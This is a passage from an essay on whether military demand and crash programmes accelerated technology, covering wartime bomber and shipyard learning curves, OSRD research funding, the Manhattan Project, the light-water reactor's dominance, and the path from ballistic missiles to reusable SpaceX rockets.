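Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of one of these plants, raises doubts about what "experience" means. Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle built nearly 7,000 B-17 bombers. The first five of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. A standard experience curve fits the data fairly well, with a saving of about 28% per doubling, but Mishina noticed a pattern in its errors, especially in 1944. As Boeing cut production and began converting the plant to a newer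 bomber, the hours per B-17 rose again to 21,357. On a simple experience curve, the hours should have kept falling, because the plant was still accumulating experience.

Mishina went through the usual explanations and rejected most of them:

- Larger facilities can't explain the saving, because Boeing had nearly all its buildings and equipment in place by the end of 1942 and the hours kept falling.
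- The aircraft did not become simpler to build. Crews kept asking for more guns and armour, and Boeing made more than 1,500 engineering changes.
- Individual workers did not become more skilled. The experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with people who had never worked in a factory, most of them women, many of whom soon left.

Aircraft did move through the plant faster, spending an average of 1.48 months there in late 1942 and 0.48 months in 1944. The superintendent of tooling credited much of this to parts that fitted together the first time, so assembly workers did not have to rework them. Boeing had designed the plant to build 75 bombers a month, and at its peak it built 362. An estimate of its capacity based on floor space and machinery would have been too low by a factor of nearly five. Forecasts made in 1940 could have been too low for the same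 reason.

Labour per M-20 kept falling after production dropped, while labour per B-17 rose. Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's result does not hold across their data, where monthly output made almost no difference once they allowed for experience and time. Ilzetzki found nearly the opposite, that the effect of past experience faded quickly once he allowed for current output, though he warns that the two are very hard to separate. Either way, large orders lowered costs. How long that benefit lasts after the customer stops buying depends on whether experience or current output matters more, and the wartime evidence doesn't settle that.

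Machinery is another rival explanation. Shipyards launched nearly 2,500 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in three years and needed less and less labour for each. Economists long treated this as a textbook case of learning. Peter Thompson then collected better data on the yards' equipment and, as Lafond and colleagues report, concluded that most of the improvement came from investment in more equipment. His result weakens the case for learning in shipyards but not the case for demand, because the yards bought the equipment to fill the orders. The explanation works less well for aircraft, since Ilzetzki's estimates hardly changed when he accounted for each plant's spending on machinery.

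The costs fell quickly, but month by month rather than all at once, as the government expected. Wright himself was in charge of American aircraft production, and officials used his law when they negotiated prices with manufacturers. The government paid $242,200 for the first B-17 of the mass-produced version and $144,824 for the last.

### Better weapons, worse factories

All this evidence follows particular products. The economic historian Alexander Field looked at American manufacturing as a whole and found that productivity fell. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, he calculates that total factor productivity fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, or by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. Four years at the second rate would leave factories about 19% less productive. In 1948, after they had gone back to civilian goods, they were still about 9% less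 productive than in 1941. Field argues that economists' interest in learning by doing has led them to overlook the harm that mobilization did.

Both sets of findings can be true. A factory that switches from cars, which it has long experience making, to armoured cars starts at the high end of a new experience curve. Its labour per vehicle can halve in two years while its workers and machines remain less productive than they were before the war. The same happens in reverse when peace returns. Field's exact rates deserve some caution because they depend on values assigned to bombers and tanks that had no market price, but the direction is what one would expect when thousands of firms change their products at once.

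Studies of wartime products support the claim that large orders make the product ordered cheaper, which is narrower than the claim that military demand speeds up progress. While a factory is building bombers, it isn't learning to build anything for its civilian customers, and studies of bomber production leave out that loss.

### Paying for research

A buyer's orders can help a technology only once there is a product to order. Before then, the buyer has to pay for research instead. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the experience curve doesn't generally hold until a technology is on the market, and its cost may even rise before that. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee found that technologies often improve substantially before anyone produces them commercially. Lafond and colleagues take this to suggest that production experience is not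 the main source of progress at that stage.

Before the war, the American government funded very little research outside agriculture. Many academics preferred this because they thought public money would distort their work. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt to create a weapons research committee. A year later it became part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Bush. The office paid universities and companies to do most of the work in their own laboratories, which was unusual at the time.

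*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) traces more than 2,200 contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, worth over nine billion dollars in today's money. The work included radar, sonar, rockets, early computing, the mass production of penicillin and the first stages of what became the Manhattan Project. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war and almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

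To find out whether the effects lasted, Gross and Sampat compared clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county. OSRD had paid for many of the 1940s patents in some clusters and for none in others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than the others, although OSRD had closed when the war ended.

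Gross and Sampat found that the firms and inventors who had done the wartime work were not behind the growth. Later federal funding helped, but the growth did not depend on it. New firms started up, others moved in, and patents came from a widening range of organisations. Employment in related industries also grew. Gross and Sampat conclude that the contracts had brought together enough people working on similar problems for each place to keep attracting more.

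The local figures probably overstate the benefit to the country, since a firm that moves to a funded county takes its inventions away from somewhere else. Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with other countries, field by field. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970. General wartime destruction abroad would have held back every field, so it can't explain this difference, but damage or restrictions that fell mainly on electronics could explain part of it. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of progress, because they give a minor improvement to a radio valve the same weight as the invention of radar.

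OSRD differed from a typical research funder in having urgent problems to solve, close contact with the people who would use the results, and staff who advised on how to manufacture them. Gross and Sampat point out that most other studies of public research funding examine small budget changes, often for basic science, so their own results on OSRD may not apply to an ordinary peacetime programme.

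The lasting benefits also took a long time to appear. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, produced nearly thirty times as many electronics inventions during the war as before it. The number dropped almost to where it had started when the contracts ended, but by 1960 the county's patenting was ten times its pre-war level.

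## Nuclear fission: a jump made by a crash programme

While wartime orders were making bombers cheaper month by month, the US government was also paying for a weapon that nobody had built before, based on a physical process discovered only at the end of 1938. The work was a crash programme, meaning a large, urgent, centrally directed effort to reach one technical goal. It produced the largest jump on AI Impacts' list.

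### From the discovery to the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy, among the products. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. They calculated that each split released an enormous amount of energy for its size. Early in 1939 other physicists confirmed that fission also released two or three neutrons. These could split more nuclei, so a chain reaction was possible in principle.

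Money came slowly. Early in 1940 the US army and navy provided $6,000 for Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard's experiments with uranium and graphite. That March Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. The real amount was dozens of times larger, but the estimate helped persuade officials that a bomb could fit in an aeroplane. Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development took on the American work in 1941. The army took over in 1942, under the name Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb that December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

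The project made two kinds of bomb material. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of ordinary uranium. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium, which also splits easily. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Its Trinity test set off the first one, a plutonium device, in the desert on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and then a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

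The programme had spent nearly two billion dollars by the end of 1945, according to a breakdown by the historian Alex Wellerstein on his blog, Restricted Data.

| Site or purpose | Spending, in millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |

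Most of the Manhattan Project's money paid for factories. Restricted Data's history of the workforce (2013) shows that construction employment peaked early in 1944 and that Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most. The project was huge for a piece of research but a small part of the war's cost. In 1996 dollars, it cost $20 billion up to August 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, or about 0.6% of the roughly $3.3 trillion the whole war cost the United States.

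### Criticality

A neutron inside a lump of uranium can split a nucleus, disappear into an impurity or escape through the surface. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is 0.9, one starting neutron leads on average to 0.9 of a neutron in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after that, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is:

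1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

That makes 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Raising k by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the total by ten, and a further increase of less than 1% multiplies it by ten again. At k = 1, which physicists call criticality, the sum no longer converges and the reaction can keep itself going. Above that point, the number of neutrons grows exponentially until something stops it.

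A bigger lump has a higher k because a smaller share of its neutrons reach the surface and escape. Fermi's team used this effect in the autumn of 1942, when it built the first reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The graphite slowed the neutrons down, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. The pile contained almost 400 tons of graphite, 34 tons of uranium oxide and just over six tons of uranium metal, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) wrote that getting enough sufficiently pure material had probably been the greatest single difficulty.

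The team could predict when the pile would become critical. The physicists had already tested thirty smaller piles, according to the Nuclear Museum. As the new one grew, they left a piece of indium foil near its centre each night and measured the foil's radioactivity in the morning. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and this measurement showed how much the pile was multiplying them.

This activity, A, would become infinite at the critical point, and it is hard to tell from a steeply rising curve when it will reach infinity. So the team also calculated R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. In a pile that could become critical only at infinite size, A would grow with the square of the radius and R²/A would stay the same. In a better pile R²/A falls, and reaches zero at the critical size. These are some of Fermi's readings:

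| Layers built | Foil activity (A), counts per minute | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Activity rose about fivefold over the fourteen layers from 15 to 29, and nearly threefold over the three layers from 51 to 54. R²/A fell much more evenly. A straight line through its values at layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and one through its values at layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. Someone plotting R²/A could therefore have predicted the critical point to within three layers by layer 45, with eleven layers still to add.

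Estimates made before the pile existed were less accurate. Fermi's team had wrapped the pile in a giant square balloon so that they could pump out the air if k turned out too low, but this proved unnecessary. The pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the project. The builders added one more layer, the 57th, and stopped.

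Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held k below 1 during construction. On 2 December the team slowly pulled out the last strip while a physicist stood by with an axe, ready to cut a rope and drop an emergency rod into the pile. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi announced that the reaction was sustaining itself. With all the cadmium out, k was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled about once a minute. It rose this slowly because a small percentage of the neutrons from fission emerge late, which gave the operators time to react. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. It had produced about half a watt.

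In a bomb, the chain reaction has to run away before the material blows itself apart. If the number of neutrons doubles in each generation, a chain that starts with one neutron needs about 81 generations to split a kilogram of plutonium, which takes less than a millionth of a second in a bomb. About half of the energy comes from the last generation. If the material flies apart five generations early, the explosion releases only about 1/32 of the energy.

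### How large the jump was

The Nagasaki bomb released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026), and weighed a little under five tons. Weight for weight, it was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful.

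In an early estimate, Grace (2015) counted fewer than two doublings of explosive power in 1,100 years, then more than eleven at once. At one doubling every 550 years, eleven would take about 6,000 years, so she estimated that the jump equalled about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' later *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at about 7,000 years. Treating the old trend as a straight line, or leaving out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000. All these figures slightly understate the jump, because they compare the weight of a complete atomic bomb with the weight of chemical explosive alone.

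Cost estimates, by contrast, show no clear improvement from the atomic bomb, let alone a jump. AI Impacts estimates that an extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs it believes the United States had built by then raises the figure to about $111,000. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy.

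The evidence is thin. The price of a single bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what the bomb had cost, and the pilot guessed about $25 million. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate date from a generation earlier and leave out the bomb casing. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices for explosives, so it could not have measured the size of a jump in years of progress even with a better figure for the atomic bomb.

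Energy is also a poor measure of destruction. A large explosion wastes much of its energy on a centre it has already destroyed, so the area the blast destroys grows only as about the two-thirds power of the energy. By this rule, a 20,000-ton explosion flattens about as much ground as 740 well-spaced explosions of one ton each. At AI Impacts' price, 740 tons of TNT would have cost about $8 million, against $335 million for the atomic bomb. This comparison leaves out fire, radiation, the terror of the weapon and the aircraft. A B-29 could carry about ten tons of ordinary bombs, so one flight with an atomic bomb replaced more than seventy, and an air force that was losing crews might have paid a lot for that.

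The power of a bomb of a given weight jumped in 1945, but atomic explosions became cheap only after the United States had built its factories and improved its designs. AI Impacts very roughly estimates a cost of $400 per ton of TNT equivalent for weapons that the country was planning in 2013.

### What caused it

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes the jump mainly to the amount of energy in the nucleus. Hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in its table, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram, while tritium, the poorest nuclear source, holds more than 580,000, with nothing listed in between. Uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb, casing included, achieved about one four-thousandth of that. Even a very inefficient first bomb could therefore be far more powerful than a chemical explosive of the same weight.

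A better energy source does not always cause a jump when people first use it. Grace points out that the first jet cars to beat the piston-engined speed record did so by only a little, and then kept getting faster. Atomic bombs might also have started out as weak as the explosives they replaced. She argues that criticality ruled this out, because a bomb with too little material fails to start a chain reaction and so does not produce even a weak explosion.

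Nuclear weapons can be weak, as one commenter objected. The Davy Crockett, a later American battlefield weapon, had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT, and poor-quality plutonium can make a bomb fizzle. But the Davy Crockett's projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it was nearly 300 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, which is still a large jump in power per kilogram.

Whether a feeble bomb would have been easier to build in 1945 depends partly on the supply of material. Oak Ridge had spent over a billion dollars by the time it had enough enriched uranium for one bomb. A crude prototype would have used much of that uranium and delayed the real weapon by months. Engineers usually start with a version that barely works and improve it, but the Manhattan Project had a strong reason to solve the practical problems on paper and with dummy materials instead. The army used the uranium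 design on Hiroshima without first testing it in a nuclear explosion.

Concentrated spending does much less to explain the size of the jump. If a slower programme had built the same bomb in 1965, the earlier trend in explosives would have advanced by about twenty more years, while the bomb was 7,000 years ahead of it. The money bought an earlier date. Oak Ridge developed several ways of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work, and its two largest enrichment plants took 52% of the whole budget. A customer with more time could have tried one method after another. Grace notes that other countries' later programmes were much cheaper, although they also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

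She also suggests that the cost may have been unremarkable because the United States kept paying to get the bomb sooner until it was no better value than ordinary explosives. This fits the figures, but she acknowledges that it is speculation. No record shows officials comparing the bomb with TNT in this way.

Physicists understood fission so late that there was no time to develop a bomb gradually. Most came to think a bomb plausible only in 1939, and within a few years it was worth a vast amount to a country at war. If they had discovered fission in 1900, countries might have spent decades openly building reactors and stockpiling plutonium. The first bomb would still have been thousands of times as powerful as TNT, but far more people would have expected it.

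### One customer and very little warning

The amount of bomb material would have been the best measure of progress, because it grew gradually while the number of bombs stayed at zero until there was enough material for one. The project's managers could track this amount and plan around it, but outsiders could not. As Restricted Data (2025) explains, production rates were among the project's most closely guarded figures, and stayed secret long afterwards, because an enemy could have used them to estimate how many bombs the United States could make.

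In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but he couldn't tell from this sign of secrecy how far they had got. The public had no warning of the jump in fission technology. Fermi's team could see it coming as they added layers to their reactor, and the government had several years' warning.

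Commercial demand played almost no part in this. Companies did much of the work, and some of it built on existing trades. National Carbon and Speer Carbon supplied most of the graphite, and Westinghouse supplied some of the uranium metal. But these firms were suppliers and contractors to the government, which was the only customer for a half-watt reactor or a few grams of plutonium.

The atomic bomb is therefore a poor example of small, profitable steps leading to a sudden change. It took many small steps, but almost none had a buyer of its own. One buyer paid for all of them in advance because it wanted the bomb, and it committed before knowing that the central idea worked. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, the army was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over the Hanford plant, which would cost about $350 million, while the Chicago pile was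 still unproven.

Christiano's reasoning about competition fits this case better than it may seem to, because there was no slightly worse version to sell. Half the necessary uranium would not have made a bomb at all. Private companies would probably have given up, or waited until reactors were profitable. The war supplied a customer that could pay for all the work needed before a bomb existed.

### From submarines to power stations

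Civilian buyers wanted electricity from fission, which required reactors hot enough to raise steam, but the wartime reactors ran at low temperatures. They were built to make plutonium, and their heat was only a nuisance, as What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* explains. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, funded four new reactors, including one for the navy.

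The navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water. Diesel engines need air, so existing submarines had to surface regularly to recharge their batteries. Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear programme, chose a reactor that used ordinary water, or light water, both to slow the neutrons and to carry away the heat. It was compact, which suited a submarine. But ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so k can reach 1 only with enriched uranium. This fuel was expensive, though the United States already had the plants at Oak Ridge to make it. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955.

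By then Rickover's team was also adapting an aircraft-carrier reactor design for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station was running less than four years after work on the site began, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to do more research before anyone built it, but lost the argument.

In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Britain and France spent about fifteen years trying to base the world's nuclear industry on a gas-cooled design with a graphite core, but sold their last one in 1967. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors had taken over the world market and only Canada's heavy-water reactor remained a possible competitor, according to a passage by the historians Irvin Bupp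 and Jean-Claude Derian reproduced in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

The economist Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that the navy's choice of the light-water reactor was largely responsible for that design's dominance. His argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that each adoption of a technology makes it more attractive to the next buyer. This happens partly because costs fall as producers gain experience, and partly because buyers know more about a design that others have already used. Cowan compares choosing a technology to playing a slot machine with several arms, each with different odds. The gambler can learn the odds only by playing, and after a few good results from one arm may never find out that another pays better.

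His notes include Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing a first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second by another 4%. Suppose a light-water plant costs 100 at first and a rival design costs 95. If the navy has already paid for the equivalent of two light-water plants, the next one costs about 84. Power companies comparing prices will sensibly choose it over the rival at 95, so the better design loses even though it would have cost about 80 with the same experience.

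Military work gave American reactor builders a real head start. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had gained much of their experience on naval reactors, had finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States. They then offered power companies complete stations at a fixed price and promised to pay for any overruns. For the Oyster Creek station in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 60% below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American subsidies for reactors abroad also went only to types tested in the United States.

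Some of this later success had little to do with experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, but the average new order was for 926. Power companies were relying on manufacturers' promises that the next, larger generation would be much cheaper, which turned out to be far from true. The navy gave light water its lead, but optimistic salesmanship and public subsidy were needed to create a world market for it.

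Cowan's other claim, that light water was inferior, is harder to establish. Heavy-water reactors had the better operating record, and by the mid-1980s Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had also become very reliable. But Cowan also cites a 1954 comparison in which a light-water design promised the cheapest electricity, at 6.4 thousandths of a dollar per kilowatt-hour, against 6.5 for a fast reactor and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled reactor with a graphite core. According to the comparison, even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error. Cowan calls a design superior if its survival would have brought the greatest net benefit, which nobody can measure for designs that never had the same money or the same number of plants. He has good evidence that a military customer chose the starting point for a civilian industry, but much weaker evidence of how much the industry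 lost as a result.

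## Long-range rockets: a jump that the trend foretold

Long-range rockets at first had only military customers, as the atomic bomb did. But armies also bought shorter-range versions, and those purchases funded each improvement before any rocket could cross an ocean. Civilian buyers came much later, and their money eventually paid for a satellite network that armed forces now depend on.

### From the V-2 to the Atlas

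In 1944 the German army began firing V-2 rockets at London, Antwerp and other cities. The V-2 was a ballistic missile, meaning that its engine ran for only about a minute and it coasted the rest of the way, like a thrown stone. It carried about a ton of explosive 200 miles and often missed its target by miles. After the war the United States and the Soviet Union both took V-2s, drawings and German engineers, and used them to develop their own rockets.

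| Rocket | Year | Who paid | Range in miles | Launch speed needed, in knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 1944 | German army | 200 | 3,400 |
| R-2 | 1950 | Soviet government | 370 | 4,600 |
| R-5 | 1953 | Soviet government | 750 | 6,400 |
| Jupiter-C, a test rocket | 1956 | US Army | 3,300 | 11,700 |
| R-7 | 1957 | Soviet government | 5,000 | 13,200 |
| Atlas | 1958 | US Air Force | 6,300 | 14,000 |

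The speeds are calculated from the ranges. Real rockets needed slightly less speed because their engines stopped well above the ground and partway to the target.

The R-2 and R-5 were useful to the Soviet Union because its likely enemies had armies in Europe. The United States, an ocean away from its rival, had less use for a 750-mile missile and was slower to pay for a longer-range one. In 1947 its air force cancelled its main study of an intercontinental rocket to save money, and it revived the idea as Atlas only in 1951. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes the change partly to American strategy. The United States had cut its armed forces by some 85% by 1947, and in the 1950s it chose to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies with nuclear weapons and the bombers and missiles to deliver them. The hydrogen bomb also made inaccurate missiles worth buying. The R-7 typically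 missed by about two or three miles and could miss by as much as six, but this mattered much less with a warhead as powerful as several million tons of TNT.

The R-7 failed in May and July 1957. On 21 August it flew about 4,000 miles, from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, although its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. Atlas also failed on its first launch that summer, but flew its full range in November 1958.

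### Why the record had to jump

A ballistic missile has to get nearly all its speed at the start. On a flat Earth without air, the best launch angle is 45 degrees and the range is:

R = v²/g

R is the range, v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The narrowest Atlantic crossing, about 1,600 miles, requires a launch speed of about 9,800 knots. Because the missile also climbs and falls, its speed over the ground is 71% of its launch speed, or about 6,900 knots, which Grace rounds to 7,000. A ballistic missile launched more slowly would fall short, whereas an aeroplane with enough fuel can cross an ocean at low speed.

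The Earth's curvature helps a little, because the ground drops away beneath the missile. The exact formula for the lowest launch speed, which gives the speeds in the table, is:

v = √(2gr·s/(1 + s))

Here r is the Earth's radius and s is the sine of half the angle the flight covers, measured at the Earth's centre. For a 1,600-mile flight, the formula gives 8,900 knots, about a tenth less than the flat-Earth formula does.

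Even the V-2 averaged about 2,400 knots over the ground. The fastest aircraft listed for 1945 in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the Lockheed Constellation airliner, crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. AI Impacts calculates that a missile crossing at 2,314 knots in 1957 would have been a hundred years ahead of the trend. German rockets were therefore fast enough for a large jump in 1944 and lacked only the range.

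The R-7 cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, by Grace's rough calculation. The 14-hour figure fits the speed of the Constellation better than that of the bombers of 1957. In January of that year, three American B-52s flew around the world, refuelling in the air, at an average of about 460 knots. At that speed, a flight from Moscow to New York would have taken about nine hours, still more than twenty times as long as the missile's.

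The number of years of progress this jump represented is much less certain. AI Impacts estimates about 500 years, and thinks the R-7 averaged between 5,000 and 10,000 knots, probably near the top of that range. Its figures imply that speeds had been rising by about 19 knots a year. But from Alcock and Brown's flight in 1919 to the B-52s of 1957, transatlantic speeds had risen by about 3.9% a year. If that percentage growth was the real trend, the R-7 was some 60 to 80 years ahead of it, which is still a big jump but doesn't meet AI Impacts' definition of a "large" one.

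Grace argues that an observer could have forecast the jump by watching both trends. At 3.9% a year, bombers would not have reached 6,900 knots until about 2027. An observer in the early 1950s therefore didn't need to know exactly when rockets would have the range to cross the Atlantic, because the delivery record would jump if they gained it at any time in the next several decades.

The date was harder to predict. Between the V-2 and the R-5, the range of the best missile grew by about 16% a year. At that rate, range would have reached 1,600 miles in 1958 and 5,000 miles in 1966, nine years after the R-7. Soviet engineers beat the trend by strapping four boosters to a central rocket and burning all five at lift-off. Soviet ranges were also secret, so foreigners lacked good figures for this calculation. Grace's forecast also depends on range continuing to grow. Growth could have stalled if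 engineers had found no way to protect a warhead from the heat of re-entry, or if governments had been content with bombers.

### What American officials expected

In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American weapons research during the war, told a Senate committee that nobody in the world knew how to send an atomic bomb 3,000 miles by rocket, and that it would not happen for a very long time. An atomic bomb then weighed nearly five tons, and a missile that missed by twenty miles would have wasted it.

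By 1954 lighter and far more powerful bombs had made an intercontinental missile more practical. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann told the air force that the United States could have one by about 1960 if it made the work a top priority. President Eisenhower gave it that priority in 1955, and the Atlas missile entered service in September 1959.

Officials also had a fair idea of Soviet progress. A National Intelligence Estimate of March 1957 judged that the Soviet Union could have an operational intercontinental missile in 1960 or 1961 and could put a satellite into orbit in 1957. The R-7 missile became operational about a year earlier than estimated, and Sputnik 1 went into orbit on 4 October 1957. People with access to the evidence had about three years' warning that such missiles were likely, and much longer if they took the V-2 seriously.

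Sputnik astonished most of the public, although both governments had announced plans for a satellite in 1955 and the Soviet Union had announced the R-7's successful test in August 1957. Engineers at RAND, a research group working for the air force, had predicted in 1946 that the first satellite might have an effect on the world comparable to the atomic bomb's.

After Sputnik, American estimates of the Soviet missile force became too high. Late in 1957 intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within about five years. By September 1961 they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The officials had predicted well when the missile would work, but they overestimated how many the Soviet government would want. The R-7 was a poor weapon, since it took hours to prepare and its liquid oxygen kept boiling away.

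### The same rockets, used to reach orbit

A slightly modified R-7 launched Sputnik only six weeks after the missile's first success. The formula for launch speed explains why it was so easy to turn the missile into a satellite launcher. For a target on the opposite side of the planet, s is 1 and the required speed is √(gr), about 15,400 knots, which is also the speed of a satellite in a very low orbit. The R-7 needed only about 16% more speed to reach orbit than to reach the United States, and it could gain that speed because it carried the 184-pound Sputnik instead of a warhead of more than five tons.

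Other missiles also became space launchers. Atlas put the astronaut John Glenn into orbit in 1962, the American Thor missile grew into the Delta launcher, and rockets descended from the R-7 have flown to orbit more often than any other family. For decades, this spin-off mostly moved technology from one part of government to another, since armed forces wanted spy satellites and space agencies wanted exploration. Commercial communications satellites created a second market, but their owners cared more about a rocket's reliability than its price, because they might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single satellite.

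The average price of launching a kilogram to low Earth orbit stayed roughly level from 1970 to 2000, NASA engineer Harry Jones reported in 2018. *SpaceX S1 Chart Pack*, a set of charts based on the rocket company SpaceX's 2026 stock-market prospectus, uses a NASA figure of about $18,500 per kilogram as the industry average before the company's Falcon 9 rocket. NASA's space shuttle, a reusable vehicle that was meant to be cheaper, cost about $1.5 billion a flight, or about $54,500 per kilogram.

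The experience curve suggests that one reason was the slow growth in total launches. The world made about 140 attempts to reach orbit in 1967 and did not beat that number until 2021. The total since Sputnik was roughly 1,000 by the end of the 1960s and 5,000 by about 2010, so it doubled only a little more than twice in forty years. Even if each doubling had cut the cost of a launch by 20%, launches would have become only about 40% cheaper. The true saving was probably smaller, because the total covers dozens of different rockets, each with its own factory and its own curve. Most rockets were also discarded after a single flight.

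### Reusable rockets and who paid for them

Falcon 9 cut the price to about $2,700 per kilogram, and the larger Falcon Heavy cut it to about $1,400, according to *SpaceX S1 Chart Pack*. SpaceX's target for Starship, its newest rocket, is about $185. That would be 99% below the old average, but so far it is only the company's projection.

The fall of about 85%, to $2,700 per kilogram after decades of little change, is less dramatic than it looks, for two reasons. First, some earlier rockets were far cheaper than average. Russia's Proton sold for about $4,300 per kilogram in 2000, according to a survey by the consultancy Futron, and after inflation Falcon 9's price was a little less than half of Proton's. Second, the $2,700 assumes a full load of 22.8 tonnes, which the rocket can carry only if it uses up the fuel it needs to land. In 2025 SpaceX put an average of about 13 tonnes into orbit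 per Falcon launch, which works out at about $5,500 per kilogram at the current list price of $74 million.

Government money mattered most at the beginning. The Pentagon's research agency helped pay for early launches of SpaceX's first rocket, a small one that failed three times before reaching orbit in 2008. NASA contributed $396 million to the development of Falcon 9 and a cargo capsule, and in December 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, it ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion. NASA set a fixed price for these flights and left the design largely to SpaceX, so the company could keep what it saved. NASA later estimated that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion to develop Falcon 9, compared with the roughly $300 million SpaceX had spent.

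These contracts also gave SpaceX a cheap way to learn to land rockets. Once a booster had done its job for a paying customer, the company could try to land it intact, and lost little if it crashed. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015. In 2017, a commercial satellite operator became the first customer to fly on a used one.

By March 2026 one booster had flown 34 times. Preparing a booster for its next flight costs about $250,000, while building a new one costs tens of millions, according to *SpaceX Files for the Largest IPO*. These cost estimates are somewhat uncertain because the prospectus doesn't disclose what a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX, as the website New Space Economy points out.

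Reuse saves money only if there is enough to launch. *SpaceX Files for the Largest IPO* reports that SpaceX made 165 Falcon launches in 2025, but only 42 were for outside customers. The other 123 carried satellites for Starlink, the company's own internet service. SpaceX had created the high-volume customer that the launch market had always lacked, funded by household subscriptions. At the end of September 2026, Starlink had about 11,100 satellites and 13.6 million subscribers, up from 7.2 million subscribers a year earlier. Its average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $83 to $69 over that year, as it expanded into poorer countries and sold cheaper plans, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*.

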